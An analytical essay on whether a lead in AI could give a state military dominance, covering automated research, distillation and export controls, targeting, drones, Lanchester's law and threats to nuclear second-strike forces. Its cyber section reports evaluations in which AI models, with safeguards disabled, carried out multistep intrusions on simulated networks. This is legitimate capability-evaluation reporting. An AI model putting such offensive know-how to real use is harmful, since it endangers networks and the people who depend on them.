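A lead could grow if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. If AI instantly does a share s of the research, measured by the time it takes now, and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times faster. The fourfold speed-up in the example would therefore require AI to take over at least three-quarters of the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require at least 90%. Experiments that need weeks on large computers would not speed up, unless AI can find ways to do without them.

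Progress might not accelerate even if AI research were fully automated, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. In a simple model, AI systems do all the research, and every doubling of the total effort spent so far doubles their capability r times. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is 1.5, each doubling of capability takes about 79% as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Nobody has a reliable measurement of r for a world in which AI does all the research, and the model also assumes that chip shortages never slow the research.

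Some measurements show AI progress getting faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and models from April 2026 exceeded that trend. According to Help Net Security, AISI could not tell whether these models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

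On broader measures, progress looks fast but steady. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved by 14 points a year, while others improved by 6. The acceleration of late 2024 therefore probably came more from a new way of building models than from automated research.

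If automated research already gave a large advantage to whoever has the best AI, the leaders should be pulling away. AISI instead found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is unreliable because it rests on few models and imitation may account for some of the speed. Still, public figures up to September 2026 did not show a widening lead.

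People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to be wary when AI companies estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

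### How rivals catch up

A rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model weights, learning from the leader's outputs, downloading a published model, or making the same discoveries itself. Theft is potentially the fastest route, because it could remove a lag of any length in a day.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that states find advanced weapons very hard to copy, even with espionage. Weapons have become far more complex over the past 150 years, and much of the knowledge needed to build them is now in the habits and experience of large organisations rather than in blueprints. Before the First World War, Germany quickly answered Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* with comparable ships. China had a much harder time matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage and access to a globalised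 economy. Engines were especially difficult, because designing and manufacturing a good one takes experience that espionage cannot supply.

Stolen model weights are a finished product, unlike stolen plans for a fighter, which the thief still has to turn into an aircraft. An exact copy of the weights performs as well as the original, and the thief can run it without the experience that the engineers needed to make it.

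Gilli and Gilli's reasoning applies better to the hardware and know-how that a thief would need besides the weights. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A thief would also need the developer's know-how to build the next model. If capability doubles every four months, a copy that the thief cannot improve is behind by a factor of 2 after four months and 8 after a year. A stolen model that could do AI research would help the thief make improvements, but only if the thief had enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas.

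Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so it requires access to the stronger model but no break-in. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it. American companies have responded with stronger defences, including hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek is reportedly among the companies affected, according to Tom's Hardware.

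A developer can distil a stronger model only from the answers it can get from that model. The Decoder suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 trails so far in hacking, where American companies have good reason to withhold the most useful answers. A leading state could go further and stop its companies from selling access altogether. That would protect its lead, but the companies would lose the customers whose payments fund the next model.

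As long as Chinese companies keep publishing strong open-weight models, a state with no AI industry of its own can download one that is perhaps four to seven months behind the frontier. To have a wide lead over such states, a leading state would have to persuade every capable developer to stop publishing. It couldn't recall the models already released, though many of the states that hold them lack the hardware to run the largest at scale.

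Rivals also discover things for themselves, which is easier once they know that something is possible. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been entirely independent.

### Export controls

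Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. The rules have changed several times, but they remain the main attempt to preserve the American lead. Chips are a better target for restrictions than model weights because nobody can copy a chip factory over the internet, and the difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe apply fully to chipmaking. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs up to 50 quadrillion.

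So far, a large disadvantage in computing power has led to a much smaller gap in model performance. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took more than 100 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. Epoch calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even a serious error would leave a wide gap in computation. Matching a model months after its release seems to take far less computing power than building it first did, whether because methods have improved or because the follower can learn from the leader's outputs.

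The controls also left a gap, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia without importing any. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. An estimate in Tom's Hardware is that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because of the new defences against distillation. It is too early to test that forecast. The article also cites Epoch for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence", but this figure appears to be Barry's, for hacking alone.

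Chips would matter more if AI took over AI research, because the number of automated researchers a country could run would depend on its supply of chips. A rival short of chips might then reach the leading state's level of capability but still progress more slowly. In that situation, a twofold lead could grow to 45-fold. This possibility also gives China a strong reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot cut off, and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

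## Turning an AI lead into military superiority

An AI lead wins battles only if it gives an army something it can use, such as better targeting, disabled enemy networks, more weapons or new kinds of weapon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supposes that the United States or China has built AGI and examines what would follow. According to CNAS, AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and converting its abilities into power could sometimes prove unworkable. The leading state would also have limited time to use its lead, since its closest rival currently trails by months rather than years.

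### Intelligence and targeting

To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an army has to photograph it or pick up its radio signals, recognise it, decide whether to attack, and get a weapon there before the launcher drives away. Drones and satellites produce more images than analysts can look at, but a model can search them all as they arrive, compare them with intercepted radio traffic, and send an officer a list of likely targets within minutes.

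A model's list of targets is useful only if most of it is right, which is hard because targets are rare. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 99,900 other vehicles. A model that recognises 95% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers will flag 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles. Only about 9% of its list is real, so people must check every entry. A better model that mistakes only 0.01% of the other vehicles would flag about ten of them, and about 90% of its list would be real. An improvement like this could change how an army fights. But the defender can respond with decoys. If it puts out 1,000 that fool the better model half the time, only about 16% of the list will be real.

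The slowest stage limits how many targets an army can hit. If an AI model finds 1,000 real targets a day, but officers can approve only 200 and the artillery has shells for only 50, the army hits 50. Faster analysis helps it choose the best 50, but it needs more shells to hit more than that.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a broader version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier, which in war makes good data and human judgement about what matters more valuable, since people use both alongside prediction. Both are often scarce in combat. Logistics offices have plentiful data and clear goals, so automation suits them, but commanders face enemies who hide, lie and do things nobody has recorded before. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect enemies to attack each other's data and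 judgement, and expect friction and controversy rather than quick robotic wars.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before general-purpose models could plan and reason as they do now. Such models can take over some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay left to officers. For example, a model can weigh a bridge's military value against the risk to civilians once someone tells it how much each matters. Their point about data holds up better, because even a very capable model has no records of a war that hasn't happened yet, although it may be able to learn from the first days of fighting faster than a human staff could.

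AI could also improve planning. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, describes how a small difference in foresight could have a large effect. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose a supply route looks best for six moves but strands the army on the eighth. A planner who can see six moves ahead will take it, and an opponent who can see ten can lure him into it. Once the leading state can plan far enough ahead to see such a trap, it gains an option that the target cannot recognise.

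Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that cleverness can achieve this much against a competent enemy. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) argues that each side in a war learns to be unpredictable. If a defender puts its reserves in the north or the south at random, and an attack succeeds only where they are absent, even a perfect reasoner will fail half the time. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which could have ended with the German forces encircled if the French and British had understood the plan sooner.

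A defender who places reserves at random is safe only while the attacker cannot see where they went. Surveillance may therefore matter more than strategic genius. Real armies also find it hard to act randomly. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces because those forces operate in patterns.

### Cyber operations

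To shut down an opposing military by hacking, the leading state's AI has to find flaws in that military's networks, break in, reach the systems that matter, and stay hidden until the right moment. The leading state's forces must then take advantage of the disruption before the target recovers.

The best public evidence about the early stages comes from AISI's simulated company networks, or "cyber ranges". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model completed a 32-step attack on one range in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version also completed a second range, focused on the technology that runs industrial machinery, in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Both networks were small and undefended,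 and the model began with a foothold inside.

In December AISI published results from a better-protected cyber range with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 12 for the newer of the two and 11 for the other. Sudden jumps like this one could make even a short lead valuable.

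Real networks would be harder to attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range ran automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

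Breaking into one network is also not enough to disable a military, which has many. If the leading state had to break into 20 networks at about the same time, with an independent 90% chance at each, it would have only a 12% chance of succeeding at all 20. It might not need all of them, and one flaw in widely used software could open several at once. But the defender would need only a few working networks to keep fighting in some form.

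Weisiger thinks hacking is where AGI is most likely to outperform people significantly, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because no method reliably crosses an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did reach Iran's isolated nuclear equipment around 2010, but it seems to have needed people to carry it in on portable drives. Weisiger also points to Ukraine, which Russia has not disabled despite having every reason to use all its cyber weapons. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers knocked out thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces relied on, but Ukraine fought on. However, Russia did not have anything like the hacking AI of late 2026, so its failure is better evidence of the value of backups and repairs than of the limits of future attacks.

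The target can also use AI for defence. If its models are six months behind, they should find many of the flaws that the leading state's models could find six months earlier. But a military with old equipment and slow approval procedures may remain exposed long after it finds them, so its real lag could be much longer than the gap between the models.

### Weapons in large numbers

Mass production takes longer than hacking, but the target cannot undo it with a software update. AI would design weapons that are easy to make, run the robots that make them, and fly the drones without a human pilot for each one. If each drone needed its own pilot, an army with a million drones and 10,000 pilots could fly only 10,000 drones at a time.

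Cheap drones may currently be helping the weaker side. The defence analyst Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, and that both technologies let smaller states fight more effectively than their size would suggest. He cites the 2026 conflict with Iran as America's first experience of this. If every state can buy similar drones and download similar software, the advantage goes to the state that can make the most drones.

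That could still be the leading state if AI makes its economy much larger than everyone else's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out how this might happen without any attack on another country. Until now, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs never changes. AGI and robots could let a country turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought models this with the equation

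Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is always k times its current size, so the larger one grows faster. Suppose the leading state has 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and k is set so that they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Leading state's output | Everyone else's output | Leading state's share |
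|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation cannot hold for long after that, because it gives the leading state infinite output in year 17. Its lesson is that the balance changes only modestly in the first ten years and most of the gain comes at the end. A larger k would shorten the process.

The leading state needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already produce more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from one-third to eight-thirds,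 its share would be 73%.) White House economists also ask, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

No country makes everything it needs, so a state that stopped trading would lose heavily at first. Forethought thinks the state might accept this loss, or separate its economy gradually, if fast growth would soon make up for it. The spread of technology is a more serious problem. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. American companies would want to sell their AI to German manufacturers, who would then use it to build robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

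A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, since no human would know the secrets. That might protect the designs, but rivals could still take apart any robot or chip the leading state exported. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and it leaves out the possibility that rivals would attack before they fell too far behind.

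The argument is weaker if the lead is only months. Forethought earlier estimated that the stock of machines and factories would double about once a year just after AGI, although it now thinks faster doubling is more plausible. At one doubling a year, a state with a twelve-month lead could double its factories before its rival began doubling its own. If the rival started with twice as many, the two would then only be level. This is a concern for the United States because, according to Situational Awareness, China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire American total.

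### Quality against numbers

How much better the leading state's weapons need to be depends on how many it has. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple answer during the First World War. Suppose A units fight B units, each unit on the first side destroys enemies at a rate α, and each unit on the second side does so at a rate β. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the fight, so the side with the larger value of quality multiplied by the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

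A force facing three times its own numbers needs nine times the quality to break even. At 20 times the quality, 1,000 units have a strength of 20 × 1,000², or 20 million, while 3,000 enemy units have a strength of 3,000², or 9 million. The difference is 11 million, so about 740 units (√(11 million / 20)) are left when the last enemy unit is gone.

| Quality of each unit in the smaller force | Result of 1,000 against 3,000 |
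|---|---|
| 5 times | Larger force wins with 2,000 left |
| 9 times | Both forces destroy each other |
| 20 times | Smaller force wins with about 740 left |
| 100 times | Smaller force wins with about 950 left |

On a fixed budget, an army that buys weapons costing ten times as much gets a tenth as many, so under the square law each must be 100 times as effective to make up for the smaller number. An AI lead that makes adequate drones cheap could therefore be worth more than one that produces a few superb aircraft.

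But the square law applies only when every unit can see and shoot at the enemy all the time, which cover prevents. When troops hide and the enemy fires blindly into an area, a larger force also presents more targets. In Lanchester's version for that case, three times the quality is enough to offset three times the numbers. AI sensors that exposed hidden troops on both sides would bring back the square law, so numbers would matter more again.

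Surprise and manoeuvre can matter as much as weapons. If the smaller force destroys half of the 3,000 before they can fire, it needs only 2.25 times the quality of the remaining 1,500. If it instead catches all 3,000 in three separate groups of 1,000, it needs three times their quality.

The law also leaves out supply. In the 20-times case, the 740 survivors could beat a second force of 3,000 with about 320 left, but they would lose to a third. Weisiger likewise argues that advanced armies have so much firepower that no weapon would last long in a war between them. A military using AGI would therefore constantly need new equipment, and the pace of resupply would limit what it could do.

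### Faster weapons research

The most ambitious claim is that AI would let the leading state skip ahead by decades. In an example from Pruet and colleagues, if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, it would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last submarine in a planned American class begins its first deployment. They do not predict this, and they report that measurements of AI's effect on science are still scarce and that expert opinion varies enormously. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making flawed theories more useful for prediction. No one knows whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster.

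Weapons also have to be physically tested and manufactured, which limits how much AI can speed up their development. Suppose a new missile takes three years to design, four to test, and three to manufacture and introduce into the forces. If AI reduces the design time to almost nothing and halves the testing time, the missile arrives in about five years rather than ten. That twofold speed-up is a large advantage in an arms race, but five years is a long time for a state whose lead is measured in months. To go much faster, AI would have to shorten testing further and speed up manufacturing too, perhaps by designing weapons that existing factories can make from familiar parts.

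The blogger pimpale reviews similar objections in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a survey of possible routes to dominance. A new weapon may need slow and costly experiments or huge amounts of energy, fit badly with the rest of the military, or fail when first used in the field. pimpale also expects the first dangerous inventions to be ones people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years, because those should be easier to reach than completely unknown technologies. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. If pimpale is right, rivals could start preparing for some of the weapons before they appear, though they may not guess which will come first.

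### How quickly armies change

Militaries often take years to learn how to use a new technology. Britain first sent tanks into battle in 1916. By 1940 France had plenty of good tanks, but Germany used its tanks better by concentrating them, giving them radios and supporting them from the air. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI will follow this pattern, with its military impact depending mainly on "the assimilation process". Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if its applications become part of military capabilities.

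This objection is weaker for some uses than for others. Once a drone fleet is in service, a software update can improve every aircraft overnight without retraining pilots. A leading state can also build new units alongside the old ones instead of reforming the whole army, as Ukraine did when it created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024. AI could also help the military adopt it by writing manuals, running exercises and identifying problems. But none of this speeds up the signing of defence contracts or persuades generals to trust systems they don't understand. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further and expects that AI beyond human ability would disrupt war immediately and totally. An immediate effect is plausible for hacking, but hard to reconcile with the time it takes to build weapons.

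Weisiger would still expect the leading state's advantages to be uncertain and easy to overstate, even after its army had learned to use AGI. A new system is likely to have blind spots that a determined enemy can find. Every successful weapon also prompts countermeasures, such as the jammers and simple netting used against drones in Ukraine. He thinks AGI would help a military most against armies that are already unprepared for modern war, and less against an advanced military that has ordinary AI.

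Weisiger's argument depends partly on both sides adapting at similar speeds, as they have in Ukraine. Suppose the target needs six months to counter each new weapon. If the leading state fields one every two years, the target is protected for most of the war, but if it fields one every two months, the target always faces three it cannot yet counter. The most important uncertainty in this step is probably whether AI research could sustain the faster pace, given the time needed for manufacturing and field testing. If Weisiger is right that advanced AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, the target would not have to match every advance to defend itself.

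## Nuclear retaliation as a limit

A country that loses every battle can still destroy the winner's cities if enough of its nuclear weapons survive. As long as a target keeps this second-strike ability, even a leading state with far better drones, hackers and factories has to be careful about what it demands.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained the reasoning in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy argues that the winner of a dispute between nuclear powers is usually the side that cares more and will run a greater risk of escalation, regardless of which side has more weapons or money. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but neither advantage has made the weaker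 state give way on the issues it cares about most.

Suppose the leading state values a concession at 20 units and would lose 1,000 if the target retaliated. Demanding the concession makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below about 2%. That chance is tiny if the demand concerns tariffs, because a nuclear exchange would destroy the target too. It is much higher if the demand threatens the target's territory or the survival of its government, since leaders who expect to fall anyway have less reason to hold back. The leading state can therefore still make small demands of a target with a second-strike capability, but the large demands that domination would require are very dangerous.

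### The arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from a Stockholm research institute, puts their military stockpiles at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert.

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that Russia's stockpile is closer to 4,400 warheads than to the 4,600 that US Strategic Command announced in March. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), that announcement was the first official American figure for the Russian arsenal in more than three decades. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) lists about 1,770 deployed US warheads and 1,930 in storage. The table's British and French figures, from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear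 Weapons*, are older, and each country has since announced plans to expand its arsenal or stopped publishing numbers.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Hardest part to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Submarines and truck-mounted missiles |
| United States | about 3,700 | Submarines |
| China | about 620 | Submarines and truck-mounted missiles |
| France | 290 | Submarines |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines, its only nuclear force |
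| North Korea | about 60 | Truck-mounted missiles |

Subtracting these from the world total leaves about 450 for India, Pakistan and Israel.

A state may have fewer warheads ready to retaliate against a surprise attack than its stockpile suggests. China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think it had at most 34 deployed in January 2026. But it has loaded missiles into three new silo fields and is developing an early-warning system. It may also keep a submarine armed with nuclear warheads on near-continuous patrol.

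Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second strike. The leading state could destroy the target's weapons before they launch, in a disarming first strike. It could disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to fire, or it could intercept the missiles in flight. An attacker would probably need to combine all three.

Govind Pimpale, who also wrote the survey of routes to dominance mentioned above, gives the most detailed case that AI could make this possible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a great power has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make the necessary satellites, missiles and interceptors much cheaper. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more sceptical, though they think very fast AI progress could change their conclusion.

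### Submarines, trucks and silos

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern boats are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. One boat may carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker would have to destroy every boat at sea almost simultaneously.

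AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to mean much separately. These could come from underwater microphones, detectors of small magnetic disturbances, and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. He thinks some laser frequencies could reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather.

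A single sighting is not enough, because the submarine keeps moving. If it travels at speed v and a weapon arrives t hours after the last sighting, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of

π(vt)².

A submarine moving at 37 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 120 square kilometres ten minutes after it was sighted, and about 4,300 after an hour. If one warhead could destroy any submarine within 2 kilometres, it would take about ten warheads to cover the smaller area and about 340 to cover the larger one. Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings, and thinks following submarines continuously would take large numbers of underwater drones.

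Winter-Levy doubts that the drones would work well enough. Most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away, and many would have to operate in waters where the target could sabotage them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where friendly sensors can protect them. The target could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of second strike for at least 20 years.

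The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, says that the Americans could track almost all the Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy also describes this advantage, but says it was never large enough for a disarming first strike. The episode shows that a nuclear power can be slow to notice or fix a weakness, even when its survival is at stake.

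Truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding and moving. They have traditionally moved in short bursts, at night or under cloud. Satellite radar works in the dark and through cloud, and AI can search its images far faster than people can, so a large constellation of radar satellites would remove much of that protection. The target could respond with tunnels, decoys and netting over the roads, or by shooting down satellites in a crisis. It could also move its launchers faster. By the formula above, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it might be in, although roads limit where it can go. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that several of these measures need no advanced technology, so a target with much worse AI could still use them.

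Silos cannot hide, so their protection is thick concrete and the difficulty of hitting them precisely. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is roughly

1 − 2^(−(R/c)²),

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and c is the median distance by which warheads miss. With R at 200 metres, a median miss of 200 metres gives a 50% chance. A miss of 100 metres gives 94%, and one of 50 metres gives more than 99.9%.

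Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that accuracy of this kind is undermining deterrence. According to Mother Jones (2006), they modelled an American first strike on Russia in 2006 and concluded that it would destroy the entire Russian arsenal, even if the American weapons performed worse than expected. Pimpale finds several of that study's assumptions optimistic. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly that accurate weapons have made hardened silos less safe and better sensors have made nuclear forces harder to hide. They recommend that the United States improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and avoid shrinking its own arsenal. Carr and MacDonald, then at MIT, replied that improving technology does not prove that a dramatically new era has begun. They wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that arms races were nearly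 inevitable.

Accuracy also affects how many people a strike would kill. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a hard target grows with roughly the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, so one that lands ten times closer can be about a thousand times weaker and still destroy the target. Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale suggests that very small, precise warheads could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, and that leaders might find such a strike easier to order.

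Even if every warhead is perfectly aimed, an attacker whose missiles fail one time in ten needs two missiles per silo for a 99% chance of destroying it. Attacking 300 silos this way would take 600 warheads, which is about a third of the deployed American arsenal but nearly all of China's stockpile.

A state can also launch its silo-based missiles before an attack arrives. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may be long enough to detect it and launch in response. Pimpale thinks submarines close to the coast could cut the warning time to about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to decide. A target that feared this could prepare to launch faster or on weaker evidence, but that would make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

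### Command and communications

The attacker might instead block the order to fire. In the United States, more than 150 systems detect attacks, inform leaders and pass on orders. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts or aircraft. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible danger and the most uncertain. He says nuclear networks may already contain flaws that a rival could exploit.

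AI would help an attacker much less against other parts of the network. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and an attacker may be unable to destroy them even if it knows exactly where they are. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are old technology and not connected to any network, although the systems that send launch orders may be more vulnerable. States can also run several separate networks with different software and use AI to defend them.

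An attacker could not safely rehearse a cyberattack on the target's real systems, because the target might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a model of those systems, even though the target keeps its networks secret. Winter-Levy thinks such a cyberattack would be most useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons carried out the rest of the attack.

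Submarines may still retaliate when their government can no longer send orders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. Goldstein and Salib expect more states to build such systems, or to give more people the authority to launch, if they come to fear AI-guided assassinations. Both measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A successful attack on the leadership could also backfire by killing the only people able to order the surviving submarines not to fire.

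### The price of an interceptor

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Pimpale's most distinctive argument is that AI could make this defence cheaper than the attack. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, a target can defeat any defence by building more missiles. AI would reverse this cost advantage if it brought the interceptor down to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million.

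This comparison assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale estimates that each of the 44 interceptors currently defending the United States against long-range missiles has a 55% chance of hitting its target. At that rate, a 99% chance of stopping one warhead takes six interceptors, so 44 are enough for only seven warheads. Decoys make this harder. The table shows the cost of stopping a $1 million missile with one warhead, first alone and then with five cheap decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from the warhead.

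| Price of one interceptor | Six interceptors, no decoys | Six for each of six objects |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $360 million |
| $1 million | $6 million | $36 million |
| $100,000 | $0.6 million | $3.6 million |

Defence costs less than the missile only with the cheapest interceptor, and only if there are no decoys or the defence can recognise them. AI might improve that recognition, but Winter-Levy notes that it would need good data on enemy decoys, which rivals have strong reason to hide or falsify. Better interceptors would also reduce the number needed. If each had a 90% chance of a hit, two per object would be enough, so $100,000 interceptors could stop all six objects for $1.2 million.

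Pimpale's evidence suggests that AI would reduce costs by less than his example requires. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated both, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. He expects production costs to fall as well, since much of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing, and he thinks military contractors have more paperwork to cut. Even so, the tenfold reduction he forecasts for military hardware would bring a $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, while the $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold reduction.

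His comparison also keeps the target's costs fixed. A rival whose AI was seven months behind could get similar savings seven months later and spend them on missiles. The cost ratio therefore applies better to a state with little access to advanced AI than to China or the United States.

Pimpale imagines a full defence of about 100,000 interceptors already in orbit, which he thinks a superpower could afford once AI had cut costs. Most would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an AI forum, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean missile soon after launch would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors. By that figure, 100,000 would stop at most about 60 similar missiles fired together from one place, and fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. That would be far too few against an intact arsenal of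 hundreds of missiles, but it might be enough after a strike had destroyed most of them.

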